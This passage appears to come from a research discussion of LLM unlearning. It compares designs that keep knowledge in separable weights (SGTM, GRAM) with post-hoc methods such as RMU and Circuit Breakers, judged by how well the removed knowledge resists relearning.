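With SGTM and GRAM, the finished model has the knowledge until someone deletes the weights reserved for it. Relearning then takes about as long as it does for a model that saw little of the subject. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for another design, in which switching off one component brings the loss on the Harry Potter books to the level of a retrained model. Editing a model after training can therefore remove knowledge if training kept that knowledge separable.

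These edits delete known weights and need no gradients, so they don't refute the strong claim. The comparison doesn't prove it either, because the post-hoc baselines were RMU, MaxEnt and Circuit Breakers, which had all already done badly against relearning in other studies. None of the comparisons included UNDO or CIR, which left much less to recover than RMU did. The three baselines did not separate the knowledge in ordinarily trained models, but a better method might.
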